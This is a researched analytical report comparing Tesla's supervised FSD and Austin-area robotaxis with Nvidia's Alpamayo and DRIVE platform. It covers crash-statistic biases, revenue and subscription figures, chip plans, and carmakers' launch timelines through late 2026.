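Germany was not among the nine, but it still influenced the product's name across Europe. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reported that Tesla now calls it "Tesla Assisted Driving" there, after Germany called the old name misleading. Tesla still sells it as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States. The European name describes a Level 2 system more accurately, and Tesla's willingness to use it makes the American name harder to defend.

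The software still made serious mistakes. In August, a driver using v14.3.7 said the car failed to stop at a railway crossing with active signals and nearly drove into a train (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*). One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show why more than 10 billion supervised miles are not the same as 10 billion miles of the car driving alone, since the outcome here depended on somebody watching.

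### The robotaxis

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car, and began offering some rides there without one in January 2026. Dallas and Houston followed in April, and by July the service had also reached three cities in Florida. The table shows the statuses Tesla gave in its July update and the state of the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, in early December.

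| Area | Supervision, July 2026 | Cybercab, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Safety driver | No |
| Austin | "Ramping Unsupervised" | Yes, since 3 September |
| Dallas | "Ramping Unsupervised" | Yes |
| Houston | "Ramping Unsupervised" | No |
| Miami | "Ramping Unsupervised" | Starts 10 December |
| Orlando and Tampa | "Ramping Unsupervised" | No |
| Phoenix and Las Vegas | Preparing, no service yet | No |

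Tesla counts seven metropolitan areas as live, but the Bay Area service differs from the others. There, a Tesla employee sits at the wheel and supervises the same Level 2 software that customers have. The service operates under a state permit for ordinary chauffeured rides.

"Ramping" could also describe a fleet in which some cars still had employees inside. Tesla had been calling its Austin service driverless since early in the year, but Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, did not report until 20 August that the fleet there appeared to be operating without supervision, after slow progress. This is probably because a few cars ran without staff at first while the rest still carried a monitor.

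Tesla's robotaxi service grew quickly from late summer. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reported a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles, with no monitor in the car, by late July and more than a million by 3 September. The total was close to 2 million by the end of September.

On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous miles". Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether this included supervised driving or tests before the service opened. If all the miles were unsupervised, the total grew fivefold in nine weeks, or about 20% a week. This is possible, since Tesla had reported weekly growth of at least 10% in October, but a change in what it counts would explain the jump just as well. Waymo, Google's sister company and the leader in American robotaxis, has driven more than 200 million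 miles autonomously.

### The Cybercab

The Cybercab has two seats and no steering wheel or pedals. In *Tesla starts offering Cybercab robotaxi rides*, Moon (2026) reported that Tesla started making the car in Texas in the second quarter, gave employees rides on the factory grounds in July, and opened it to passengers in Austin in September.

In November Tesla invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for personal use. At $29,990, it is the cheapest Tesla. However, using its autonomous features requires a subscription of about $3,600 a year, according to Cabral (2026), in *Tesla invites select customers to order their own driverless Cybercab*. The car can't be driven any other way, so the subscription is effectively part of the price. Buyers also pay a nonrefundable $1,000 deposit, and deliveries could begin in December, according to Klender (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for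 $29,990, slated for December deliveries*.

Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, argued in October that private buyers would not be able to use the Cybercab at all. The objection is serious because the Cybercab has no supervised mode. A Model Y owner can take over wherever FSD is not good enough, but a Cybercab can go only where Tesla lets it drive alone, which in early December meant parts of a few cities. "Useless" may be an exaggeration for somebody in central Austin who wants to travel within the service area, but anyone who regularly leaves that area would need a second car.

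Tesla also has to satisfy NHTSA, the federal safety regulator. Many federal safety standards assume that a car has a driver and controls, and Tesla has self-certified that the Cybercab meets them. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions about how the car does so. Tesla asked for more time, and 苏 reported that the agency allowed only 30 days, until 30 October. The questions are not a finding that the car breaks the rules, but such a finding would affect both the robotaxi service and sales.

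### What the safety figures compare

In June, Elluswamy said that over more than 10 billion miles, people using FSD had been twice as safe as people driving by hand with Tesla's active safety features on. He did not say which crashes he was counting. In late 2025, Tesla claimed on its website that supervised FSD had seven times fewer major collisions than the American average. It counted a collision as major if it was severe enough to set off an airbag or a similar restraint, and attributed a crash to FSD if the system had been on at any point in the five seconds before.

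Much of the difference between seven and two comes from the comparison group. The average American car is more than twelve years old and lacks many of a new Tesla's safety features. Its driver may also be younger or poorer than a Tesla driver. Elluswamy's figure is better because it compares Teslas with Teslas, which removes most of the effect of the car.

The type of road can still distort the comparison. Suppose FSD and human drivers are equally safe, with one crash per 4 million miles on motorways and one per million in cities. If 80% of FSD miles are on motorways, FSD has 0.4 crashes per million miles overall. If only 40% of manually driven miles are on motorways, human drivers have 0.7. FSD then looks 1.75 times as safe, even though it is no safer on either type of road. Elluswamy said the advantage holds in cities as well as on motorways, and Tesla's website separates the two. That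 solves part of the problem, but the city category still combines quiet suburban streets with harder places to drive, such as six-way junctions.

Drivers also choose when to use the system. They may leave it off in snow or at roadworks, and take over when a situation looks difficult. If they crash more than five seconds after taking over, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving. Careful people may also be more or less likely to use FSD, and the published averages can't show which. A fair test would compare the same drivers with and without FSD, on the same roads in similar weather, or switch it on for some owners at random.

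No adjustment of this kind would show how safe FSD is alone, because the figures come from cars with an attentive human who prevents some of the crashes. They are relevant to somebody deciding whether to use FSD on the way to work, but assessing the robotaxis requires data from cars with nobody supervising them.

NHTSA's actions on the supervised system involve faults that are not visible in average crash rates. In February 2023 Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars because FSD could make mistakes such as rolling through stop signs or going straight from a turning lane, and fixed them with a software update. In October 2025 the agency opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of cars breaking traffic laws while using FSD, including by running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. These reports come from a very large amount of driving, so they are consistent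 with a low average crash rate, but the same mistakes would be much more dangerous in a car without a driver.

Companies must also report certain crashes of automated cars to NHTSA. By Electrek's count, Tesla had reported 14 involving its Austin robotaxis by mid-January 2026, and nearly all of that driving took place with an employee on board. The raw count is easy to misread because it includes crashes in which someone else hit the robotaxi, while human drivers never report many of their own minor collisions. The written descriptions would help show who was at fault, but Tesla asked the agency to keep them confidential in its early reports. Waymo makes its descriptions public and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, which removes much of the bias from road type.

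Tesla's fatality rate will take longer to measure. About one person dies for every 80 million miles driven on American roads. Even if all of Tesla's 10 million robotaxi miles were unsupervised, a fleet as safe as the average driver would have had close to a 90% chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash. Minor collisions are frequent enough to assess the fleet's safety much sooner, provided Tesla publishes what happened in each one and how many miles its robotaxis drove without a supervisor.

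## How do the two ways of doing business differ?

Tesla sells its driving system to the people who use its cars. Nvidia sells chips and software to carmakers, which then have to build and sell the cars.

### What Nvidia earns from cars

A carmaker can pay Nvidia for data-centre systems that train and test driving software, for the computer in each car, and for a DRIVE AV licence. Alpamayo is free, but it increases demand for the rest because a company that downloads it needs powerful chips to train it further and run simulations, and eventually a computer for the car. Alpamayo's current licence doesn't require anyone to stay with Nvidia. A carmaker could distil Alpamayo into a model for another company's chip, but its engineers would have to redo much of the work that makes the software run quickly on CUDA, the programming platform for Nvidia's chips.

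So far, cars account for very little of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia (2026) reported automotive revenue of $604 million for the quarter that ended on 25 January 2026, or 0.9% of its total of $68.1 billion. For the full year it was $2.3 billion, about 1.1% of the total. Automotive revenue grew by 39% over that year, but in the last quarter it was only 6% higher than a year earlier, so growth had slowed by the time of the CES announcements.

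Those are the latest figures available, because Nvidia then stopped reporting automotive revenue separately. Our World in Data (2026) compared the old and new accounts and found that a new category, "Edge Computing", combines cars with gaming, professional graphics and some smaller sales. Edge Computing brought in $8.2 billion, or 7% of Nvidia's revenue, in the quarter that ended in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Gaming had been by far the largest of the businesses in that category. Even if automotive revenue had doubled since January, it would be about 1% of Nvidia's total revenue.

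These numbers leave out some of what carmakers pay, since Nvidia counts the systems they buy for training as data-centre revenue. But investors can no longer check whether the January announcements led to more sales of car computers and software.

Nvidia's driving software is a small part of a very rich company. Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development between May and July, so it can support the software for years before the software makes a profit. But data centres now provide 93% of revenue, and managers could cut a business as small as this one without hurting the company much. Jensen Huang, who presented Alpamayo in January, has since stepped down as chief executive, and the finance chief, Colette Kress, is filling in, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). A new chief executive may care less about cars than Huang did.

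### What Tesla earns from FSD

Tesla's published count of "active FSD subscriptions" also includes people who bought the system outright, but not those on free trials. The figures up to June 2026 are from Tesla's second-quarter filing, and the September figure is from its third-quarter results, as reported by 刘 (2026) in *特斯拉第三季度净利润下滑43%，马斯克谈FSD入华进展*.

| End of | Active FSD customers |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 0.95 million |
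| September 2025 | 1.04 million |
| December 2025 | 1.10 million |
| March 2026 | 1.28 million |
| June 2026 | 1.48 million |
| September 2026 | 1.74 million |

Growth sped up after Tesla stopped selling FSD outright in February. In the third quarter, more than 75% of new Teslas delivered in North America came with FSD, almost 20 percentage points more than in the second quarter. Some of those buyers may cancel, so the number of active customers is the better measure. It rose by 260,000 in a quarter when Tesla delivered about 487,000 cars worldwide.

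Tesla doesn't say how much it earns from FSD. If all 1.74 million customers paid the American price of $99 a month, they would bring in about $517 million a quarter. The real figure is probably lower, because many of them paid once, years ago. Even $517 million is less than 2% of Tesla's revenue of $28.0 billion, and less than the last automotive revenue Nvidia reported.

FSD matters more to Tesla's profit. Tesla made an operating profit of only $718 million in the quarter, and an extra subscriber costs it little. The automotive business took in about $42,000 per car delivered at a gross margin of 18.5%, leaving roughly $7,800 per car before costs such as research. A customer who subscribed to FSD for ten years would pay $11,880.

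Tesla also needs the money to replace income it is losing from regulatory credits, which other carmakers buy to help them meet emissions rules. 苏 reported that this income fell by 73% in a year to $113 million, a drop of about $300 million. At $99 a month, the 700,000 FSD customers added over the same year would bring in at most $208 million a quarter, so FSD's rapid growth has not yet made up for the lost credits. Robotaxi rides could eventually earn more, but the service is still too small to change Tesla's finances.

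### What the customer pays

In January, Mercedes-Benz quoted $3,950 for three years of MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, or about $110 a month. At $99 a month, FSD costs $3,564 over the same period, which is $386 less. Mercedes-Benz has not announced prices for the 2027 launch, so the comparison may change.

The gap is much wider for people who want help driving only on holiday trips. Someone who subscribed to FSD for three months each year would pay $891 over three years. Tesla's move to subscriptions only was worse for heavy users, because buying FSD outright in the US had cost $8,000, less than seven years of monthly payments.

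The two prices are close enough that quality and the choice of car will usually matter more to drivers. Tesla keeps its whole fee, while the Mercedes-Benz price has to cover Nvidia's work as well as Mercedes-Benz's own.

Nvidia can make up for a smaller share by selling to more carmakers. If driving software costs $2 billion a year to develop, a company that sells 2 million cars a year must recover $1,000 from each, while a supplier whose customers sell 10 million needs only $200. Tesla spent $2.76 billion on research and development in the third quarter, or about $5,700 for each car it delivered. That sum also paid for robots, chips and new vehicles, but it shows how expensive it is for one carmaker to develop everything itself. The supplier's advantage depends on carmakers selling those millions of cars with its software, which they had not done by December 2026.

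### Does Tesla's fleet give it better data?

Tesla's main argument for building everything itself is that its customers' cars provide recordings no supplier can match. The advantage is largest for rare events. Suppose a situation occurs once every million hours of driving. Tesla's fleet, which drives 4.4 million hours a day, would encounter it about four times a day. A supplier with 1,000 test cars, each driving ten hours a day, would encounter it about once every 100 days. Tesla's customers also pay for their cars and electricity, whereas a supplier pays for its test cars and usually for their drivers.

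But a much larger fleet does not make the software proportionally better, because models usually improve more slowly as they get more data. If each tenfold increase in data removed a fifth of the remaining errors, a company with 1,000 times as much data as its competitor would make about half as many errors. That lead is valuable, but far smaller than the lead in data. Simulation can narrow it further, because engineers can turn one recording of a skidding car into thousands of variations.

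Two comparisons also suggest that the company with the largest fleet may not win. Waymo's robotaxis have driven far more miles than Tesla's, although Tesla collects data from a much larger fleet. Waymo uses more sensors and detailed maps, and it has spent years working on driving without a human in the car. In China, carmakers that use local systems compete strongly with Tesla. According to 刘, Elon Musk told investors in October that Tesla had not yet established a real lead there. Tesla's global fleet may help less in China, where the company is still waiting for broader approval.

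The fleet is probably most useful for finding unexpected failures and adapting to new places. It can also show how often something goes wrong, which a simulator cannot do reliably unless its designers already know how common each situation is. These are large advantages for a supervised system sold around the world, but they are less decisive for a robotaxi in one city, because a smaller fleet can drive the same streets many times.

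Nvidia relies on test cars, simulation and whatever recordings its customers agree to share. Those customers could in principle supply many recordings. 苏 reported that Tesla has delivered more than 10 million cars, and ten carmakers could match that if each sold a million cars with suitable cameras.

The carmakers would have to agree to pool their recordings, though, and they have a reason to refuse. If Mercedes-Benz paid to collect difficult scenes from its customers' cars, it would not want Nvidia to use them to improve a competitor's system. Each carmaker could keep its recordings and train its own version of the model, but then Nvidia would have many medium-sized collections instead of one very large one. Cameras also sit at different heights and angles on different cars, so engineers have to adapt recordings from one type of car before using them for another. Most Teslas have similar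 cameras, and one company decides what they record.

### Who decides, and who answers for a crash?

Tesla tests new software internally and can send it to millions of cars without an outside partner's approval. Nvidia cannot release driving software to Mercedes-Benz owners unless Mercedes agrees. This slows Nvidia down, but it also adds a check by the company whose name is on the car.

When a Level 2 car crashes, the driver is primarily responsible, whichever company wrote the software. But the carmaker can share the blame, even if its manual tells drivers to pay attention. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system, took his eyes off the road to look for a phone he had dropped. The jury awarded about $243 million against Tesla, which said it would appeal.

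Responsibility is harder to divide when a carmaker uses a supplier. Under American rules, a carmaker has to recall its cars for a safety defect even if a supplier made the faulty part. It may then try to recover the cost from the supplier under their contract. The contract between Nvidia and Mercedes-Benz isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how much Nvidia would pay if DRIVE AV caused a crash.

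Liability matters more at Level 4, where no driver is supervising. Tesla builds its robotaxis, writes their software and runs the service, so an injured passenger would know which company to pursue. In a robotaxi with Nvidia's software, the carmaker, a sensor supplier, Nvidia and a ride-hailing company could blame one another. They can settle liability in advance by contract, but they have to negotiate it for every partnership. Tesla avoids those negotiations but has no partner to share the cost of a claim.

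A shared platform saves time, but a carmaker that relies on one may lose control over what makes its cars different and over part of the profit. S&P Global called this trade-off the carmakers' "central strategic dilemma". If two brands license the same software, a big improvement to it gives neither an advantage. They can still compete on comfort, price and driving style. For many buyers that may be enough, since carmakers have long bought brakes and airbags from the same few suppliers.

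Airbags also show the danger of relying on one supplier. Takata, a Japanese company, sold faulty airbags to 19 carmakers, and American recalls covered about 67 million of them. A fault in shared driving software could also affect many brands, although a carmaker can often fix software remotely. Tesla has a similar risk within its own fleet, since a single error can affect every car that runs the same software version.

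A carmaker can protect itself by using several suppliers, as Mercedes-Benz does with Nvidia, Momenta and Wayve. This gives it more bargaining power and a replacement if one supplier falls behind. But it has to test several systems and gives up some of the savings that made buying from a supplier attractive.

### Which model is faster?

A company that designs both the car and the software can change them together. If Tesla's engineers want another camera or a chip that suits a new kind of network, they do not have to convince a customer or wait for a supplier's next product. They also know exactly which computers and cameras their software will run on.

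Nvidia has to support many cars that other companies designed. If ten carmakers each used its software in five models, engineers would have to adjust and test it for 50 combinations of size, weight, brakes and camera positions. DRIVE Hyperion reduces this work by giving carmakers a standard set of computers and sensors, but the carmakers still choose the shape of the car and when to replace it.

Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia chose Nvidia's Orin computer in 2020, but most Western buyers of the Mercedes-Benz CLA will not get the city-driving function until 2027. By then Nvidia will have moved on to its newer computer, Thor. Nvidia can develop an AI model quickly, but a car already on the road may not have the computing power to run it.

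Tesla has also had long delays, even though it designs everything itself. It has promised customers unsupervised FSD in 2027, Lambert reported, which would be 11 years after it first announced full self-driving hardware. Tesla has also changed its cars faster than it can upgrade the ones it sold earlier. Owners with the AI3 computer received a smaller version of the software, and Musk said in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the computers of those who had bought FSD. Tesla would pay the full cost, because it designed the computer and made the promise.

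On the available evidence, Tesla is faster at improving a system that its customers already use, because it can release an update, collect the failures and train again without negotiating with anyone. Nvidia's approach may be faster for a carmaker starting with almost nothing, since the carmaker can buy years of finished work. The CLA is a poor test of this because it was the first car with the full software, and Nvidia was still building much of that software. A second or third carmaker's launch would be a better test.

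### Is Nvidia the Android of cars?

Google offers Android to many phone makers and earns its money mainly from advertising, while Apple keeps its software for its own phones. Nvidia similarly plans to give away a model to increase demand for its other products. The carmakers fear becoming like the Android phone makers that sold similar products and made little profit.

Android runs on roughly 70% of the world's smartphones, yet Apple, which makes most of the rest, became one of the most profitable companies in history. If self-driving cars followed the same pattern, Nvidia's customers could sell most of them and Tesla could still do extremely well. The comparison with phones is therefore not a good reason to predict that Tesla will lose.

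Tesla, however, is less profitable than Apple, which could afford to design its own chips and software because it made a large profit on every phone. Tesla's operating margin in the third quarter was 2.6%, and its net income fell 43% from a year earlier, to $787 million. FSD may eventually give Tesla margins closer to Apple's, but for now its low-margin car business has to pay for most of the development.

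Apps also helped Android grow, because more users attracted more developers, whose apps attracted more users. Driving software has no similar market, because owners do not install other companies' apps to steer the car. A Mercedes-Benz driver gains nothing directly when another carmaker chooses Nvidia. The driver could gain indirectly if both carmakers' recordings improved the same model, but that again requires competitors to share data.

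Safety makes the difference larger. A phone maker can adapt Android, test it for a few months and fix the remaining faults after launch. A carmaker has to show that the software works with its brakes, steering and sensors, because a fault can kill someone. Copying the software is cheap in both industries, but in cars much of the expense comes after the software is copied.

Nvidia also sells the chips, which Google mostly leaves to companies such as Qualcomm. In this respect Nvidia is more like Google and Qualcomm combined, and carmakers would depend on it more than most phone makers depend on either. But carmakers can still choose among several driving systems and may never settle on a common one, whereas phone makers had few good alternatives to Android after Windows Phone and BlackBerry failed.

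### Tesla is also Nvidia's customer

Tesla stopped using Nvidia's computers in its cars in 2019, but it still trains its models on tens of thousands of Nvidia chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, 50,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue of Nvidia's automotive business in the year to January 2026. The real price depends on the chip and the contract, but by this rough estimate Tesla can be worth more to Nvidia than many of the carmakers that use its driving platform.

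Nvidia profits when Tesla trains larger models and when other carmakers spend more to catch up. It would still prefer the other carmakers to succeed, since they may buy its chips for both their data centres and their cars. Tesla buys Nvidia's chips only for its data centres, and has tried for years to buy fewer of them.

Tesla's best-known attempt was Dojo, a training computer with chips that Tesla designed. The company disbanded the Dojo team in August 2025, and Musk said it made little sense to develop two very different chips at once. Tesla has since revived the project. In November 2026, ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026) reported that Tesla's new plans included Dojo 3 for training and two generations of chips for running finished models. Tesla also renamed those two generations from AI5 and AI6 to SI5 and SI6.

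Dojo 3 is unlikely to replace Nvidia's chips in Tesla's Texas training centres soon. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap* describes it as "headed to space", where Musk wants to put data centres. A training chip also needs fast connections to thousands of others and software that keeps them in use, and Nvidia has worked on both for much longer than Tesla.

Tesla is much further along with the chip for its next cars. *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) reported in July that Tesla had sent the finished AI5 design to Samsung, months after it sent a version to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Samsung has since started making the chip for FSD and Tesla's Optimus robots, according to Design & Reuse's *Samsung Starts 2nm AI5 Chip Production for Tesla FSD and Optimus*. Using two factories protects Tesla if one has problems, but its engineers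 have to prepare the design twice.

*Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips* (Lee, 2026) reported Musk's claim that AI5 could do two to three times as much work per watt as Nvidia's products in cars and robots, at about 10% of the cost. The efficiency claim is plausible because Tesla can leave out anything its own networks do not need, while Nvidia has to serve customers with different software. Greater efficiency would also be useful in an electric car. Suppose AI5 used 300 watts for work that takes a competitor's computer 750. A car that uses 160 watt-hours per kilometre needs 4.8 kilowatt-hours for an hour of city driving at 30 km/h. In that hour, the competitor's computer would use 0.45 kilowatt-hours more than AI5, or about 9% of the energy needed for driving.

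The cost claim needs more caution. The price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit and a share of its development costs. If Musk was counting only what Tesla pays the factory for each AI5, he left out what Tesla spent designing it. That design cost per chip will be much higher if Tesla uses only a few hundred thousand chips before moving on to the next design than if it puts them in millions of cars and robots.

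## How soon could carmakers using Nvidia put pressure on Tesla?

The day after Nvidia's keynote, Elon Musk estimated that carmakers using Nvidia's technology could put pressure on Tesla in "5 or 6 years, but probably longer", which means 2031 at the earliest. By early December 2026, two of Nvidia's customers planned to sell supervised city driving in Western markets or South Korea well before 2031. There was much weaker evidence that cars able to drive without supervision would challenge Tesla that early.

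### What Musk, Elluswamy and Huang said

Musk first responded on the evening of 5 January. He wrote on X that Nvidia was doing "just exactly what Tesla is doing", and would find it easy to reach 99% but "super hard to solve the long tail", as Sri (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Shrugs Off Nvidia’s Alpamayo Hype, Says Tesla Is Already There*. He gave a timetable the next day, in a post reproduced in Tesla North's *Elon Musk* (2026). Together, the two posts make this argument:

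1. It is easy to build a system that works most of the time, but rare situations are very hard.
2. A system that "sort of works" therefore needs several years to become much safer than a human.
3. Older carmakers will take several more years after that to build cameras and AI computers into their cars at scale.
4. Nvidia's technology may therefore put pressure on Tesla in five or six years, but probably later.

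Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, responded to the idea that reasoning was new. He wrote that FSD already used some reasoning to reroute around construction and choose parking, and that more would follow in the first quarter, according to Teslarati's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang explains difference between Tesla FSD and Alpamayo* (2026). His statement supports Musk's claim that Tesla was already doing the same thing, but only for two fairly narrow tasks.

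Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, heard about Musk's response during a television interview on 6 January. He said he wouldn't be surprised if Tesla's system already reasoned, and called it the most advanced in the world, according to ThePrint's *Nvidia, Tesla chase same self-driving goal via varying paths*, a Bloomberg report. In a Q&A at CES, he said the companies differ because Nvidia doesn't build self-driving cars: "We build the full stack so others can." He said Tesla buys Nvidia's training systems, while Waymo, XPeng and Nuro buy its in-car computers.

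Huang had a commercial reason to be polite. Musk has said Tesla will have spent about $10 billion in total on Nvidia training hardware by the end of 2026. But Huang did not endorse Musk's timetable. He predicted that hundreds of millions of cars would have "great autonomous capability" within ten years. Tesla delivers about 2 million cars a year, so his forecast requires other carmakers to succeed too.

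### Does reasoning shorten the long tail?

Nvidia and Musk agree that rare situations are the main problem. Nvidia argued in January that end-to-end models handle situations outside their training poorly, and that a model able to reason about cause and effect could work out what to do. A person who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still knows to avoid it. If a driving model could do the same, a carmaker would need fewer recordings of rare situations and might catch up with Tesla faster than Tesla's own history suggests.

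Nobody has yet shown on public roads that reasoning helps cars handle the long tail of unusual situations. Alpamayo's measured improvements came from recorded drives and simulations, and some were too small to mean much. In November, the Mercedes-Benz system still needed a human to take over at roadworks, a typical long-tail situation. Tesla also uses reasoning, and a driver reported in August that FSD had nearly driven into a train. These cases show that reasoning hasn't solved the problem, though it may still help. A convincing test would run the same car with and without reasoning over many thousands of miles and compare how often the driver had to take over.

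Nvidia's executives nevertheless suggested in January that Level 4 might arrive "sooner than a lot of people think". TechInsights' *One-Two Punch of NVIDIA’s Alpamayo and Rubin Could Accelerate AV Deployment* (2026) questioned whether faster training in data centres would speed up deployment in production cars. The doubt is reasonable because a carmaker still has to test each new model in its own vehicles.

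Musk's "several years" is plausible for a system that has to drive alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles and needs to get to one every 500,000. Its error rate must fall by a factor of 5,000, which takes about twelve halvings. That would take about three years if each halving took three months, or six years if each took six months. Reasoning would help a great deal if it made each halving faster, but there is no evidence that it does.

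Tesla's experience also fits Musk's estimate. Tesla gave its city-driving software to a small group of owners in October 2020 and offered its first robotaxi rides without an employee in the car in January 2026, more than five years later. A company that starts now may need less time because it can learn from Tesla's mistakes and use much better AI.

However, a carmaker can take customers from Tesla before it finishes this process. It only needs a supervised system of similar quality to FSD in a car that people want. Tesla had 1.74 million FSD customers in September, and their cars still rely on a human to handle rare situations. By Musk's argument, Nvidia's customers don't count as competition until they build something much safer than a human, but Tesla did not have to meet that standard to sell FSD.

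### Do carmakers have to wait to fit the hardware?

In Musk's timetable, the software and hardware stages are consecutive. If each takes three years, the total is six, the upper end of his estimate. If carmakers install the hardware while Nvidia improves the software, both stages could take as little as three years in total, and the pressure on Tesla could start in early 2029.

Some carmakers, including Mercedes-Benz, have sold cars with the necessary cameras and computer before the city-driving software was ready, much as Tesla did from 2016.

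Hyundai Motor Group, which includes Kia, is also preparing early by standardising its vehicles' sensors around Nvidia's DRIVE Hyperion 10 design, according to *Hyundai Motor Group targets hands-free urban driving by 2029* (Lee, 2026). Its first cars on this platform will use cameras, ultrasonic sensors and a radar but no lidar, which makes the equipment cheaper to fit to ordinary models.

Musk has a better case for cars that drive themselves. A software update cannot turn today's CLA into a Level 4 car. Carmakers have to design backup steering, braking and computing into new models, and a new model usually takes years to develop.

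He is also right that scale matters. A few thousand luxury cars with Nvidia's system would hardly affect Tesla, but Hyundai and Kia, which together sell more than 7 million vehicles a year, could have a much larger effect. If a tenth of those vehicles had the system, that would be 700,000 a year, equal to the number of FSD customers Tesla added in the year to September 2026. Many buyers would not pay for the software, but the group could offer it to a lot of people within a year or two of launch.

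### Musk's record as a forecaster

Musk has often predicted driverless Teslas too early. In 2019 he expected robotaxis with nobody inside in 2020. In January 2025, investors were asking whether Tesla would keep its promise to launch unsupervised driving in Texas and California that year (Fortune, 2025). Tesla missed that deadline by weeks in Texas and by much longer in California. Two days after Musk's post about Nvidia, The Verge ran a headline about him missing his FSD goals again (listed in The Gentle Light, 2026).

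Musk's estimate of how much data Tesla needs has also been a poor guide. According to Guessing Headlights' *Well, That Escalated Quickly*, he had recently raised the amount needed for safe unsupervised driving to about 10 billion miles. Tesla began offering robotaxi rides without staff before its fleet reached that mark. The fleet has since passed it, but owners still have to supervise their cars.

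These mistakes all overstated the speed of Tesla's progress, so they don't show that Musk underestimates his rivals. If they show that self-driving is harder than even Tesla expected, Nvidia's customers will probably be late as well. But each delay at Tesla gives other companies more time to catch up. Because Musk has an interest in telling investors that competition is far away, his reasons matter more than his confidence. The weakest of them is the claim that carmakers will wait to install the hardware.

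### Which of Nvidia's customers have set a date?

Companies that announce they are "adopting Nvidia" can be making very different commitments. A carmaker that builds on DRIVE Hyperion, for example, can run either Nvidia's driving software or its own, as Potter explains in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*. Lucid, JLR and Uber were only "showing interest" in Alpamayo in January, but Lucid and Uber have since made more definite plans.

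| Company | Earlier statement | Latest plan or status |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai and Kia | Motorway assistance from 2027, full system in 2028, using Hyundai's software | Nvidia-based motorway system in the first half of 2028 and city system in the second half; Hyundai's own software in late 2029 |
| Uber | Interest in Alpamayo | Robotaxis in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027, 28 cities by 2028 |
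| Lucid, with Bolt | Interest in Alpamayo | Data collection in Madrid in 2027, at least 25,000 robotaxis later |
| Mercedes-Benz S-Class | Robotaxi for Uber, no launch date | Wider partnership with Nvidia |
| Stellantis | Production of robotaxis from 2028 | On Nvidia's list of companies adopting DRIVE AV |
| Volvo Cars | Level 2+ cars in the early 2020s | City driving and later automated driving in future cars |
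| BYD, Geely, Isuzu and Nissan | None | Building Level 4-ready vehicles on DRIVE Hyperion |
| JLR | Interest in Alpamayo | No named car or date |

Apart from Mercedes-Benz's supervised system, Hyundai's plan is the most specific for cars that people can buy. Hyundai has delayed Atria, its in-house rival to FSD, from late 2027 to 2029 and is turning to Nvidia to fill the gap, Jin (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor to roll out in-house driver-assist system in 2029*. The Nvidia-based city system should therefore arrive about a year before Atria.

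The delay is smaller for buyers than those headlines suggest. In July 2025, Hyundai planned to introduce motorway assistance from 2027 and a car with all its driving technology by 2028, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyundai to Mass-Produce Vehicle Integrating Autonomous Driving and SDV Technologies by 2028*. With Nvidia's help, the motorway function would arrive up to 18 months later than planned, and the city function would still arrive in 2028. Hyundai also wants to let drivers take their hands off the wheel in cities, which Mercedes-Benz does not allow.

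Park Min-woo, who leads Hyundai's work on driving software and used to work at Nvidia, called the 2029 date a "strategic choice" to avoid rushing an immature system. That description plays down a two-year delay, but using a supplier in the meantime makes sense. Park said Hyundai would design the technology with Nvidia and use data from the cars that carry it to improve Atria. If that works, Nvidia could lose some of Hyundai's business from 2029, but Tesla would have to compete with both systems.

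Hyundai's dates are far from certain. Hyundai Motor and Kia announced the wider deal in March in *Hyundai Motor, Kia and NVIDIA Expand Strategic Partnership* (2026). It covers selected cars and robotaxis from Motional, the group's American joint venture. BriefGlance's summary, *Hyundai, Kia Deepen NVIDIA Partnership to Internalize Autonomous Driving AI*, noted that the deal still depended on a final agreement. Hyundai gave dates by half-year in September, which suggests that the plan had become firmer.

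The group has also missed earlier targets. By October 2025, it had delayed its Level 3 system for five years in a row, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai hits a pothole on the road to robotaxis* (2025). Kia has delayed its first "software-defined" cars, which depend on central computers and remote updates, by about a year, to 2028, according to Reuters's *Kia delays launch of software-focused cars, unveils big hike to investment plans*. These cars are due in the same year as the group's Nvidia-based systems, so another delay to their electronics could delay the driving software too.

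Hyundai failed a state-run driving test in South Korea on 2 December and had to postpone its road trials there, according to *Hyundai's 2-track self-driving bid risks losing control of software future* (Lee, 2026). Hyundai planned to use the trials to train and test its own AI, Atria, so the failure is probably a bigger problem for Atria than for the Nvidia-based cars. Chung Euisun, the group's executive chair, said self-driving cars would become much more common in two to two and a half years. Critics told Lee that Tesla and Chinese carmakers could extend their lead in that time.

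### The robotaxi plans

The earliest date for driverless cars running Nvidia's software is the first half of 2027, when robotaxis with its complete software are due to start on Uber's network in Los Angeles and San Francisco. The plan, which Nvidia announced in March, extends to 28 cities on four continents by 2028, according to GamesBeat's *Four major car makers adopt Nvidia Drive Hyperion for high-automation self-driving cars*.

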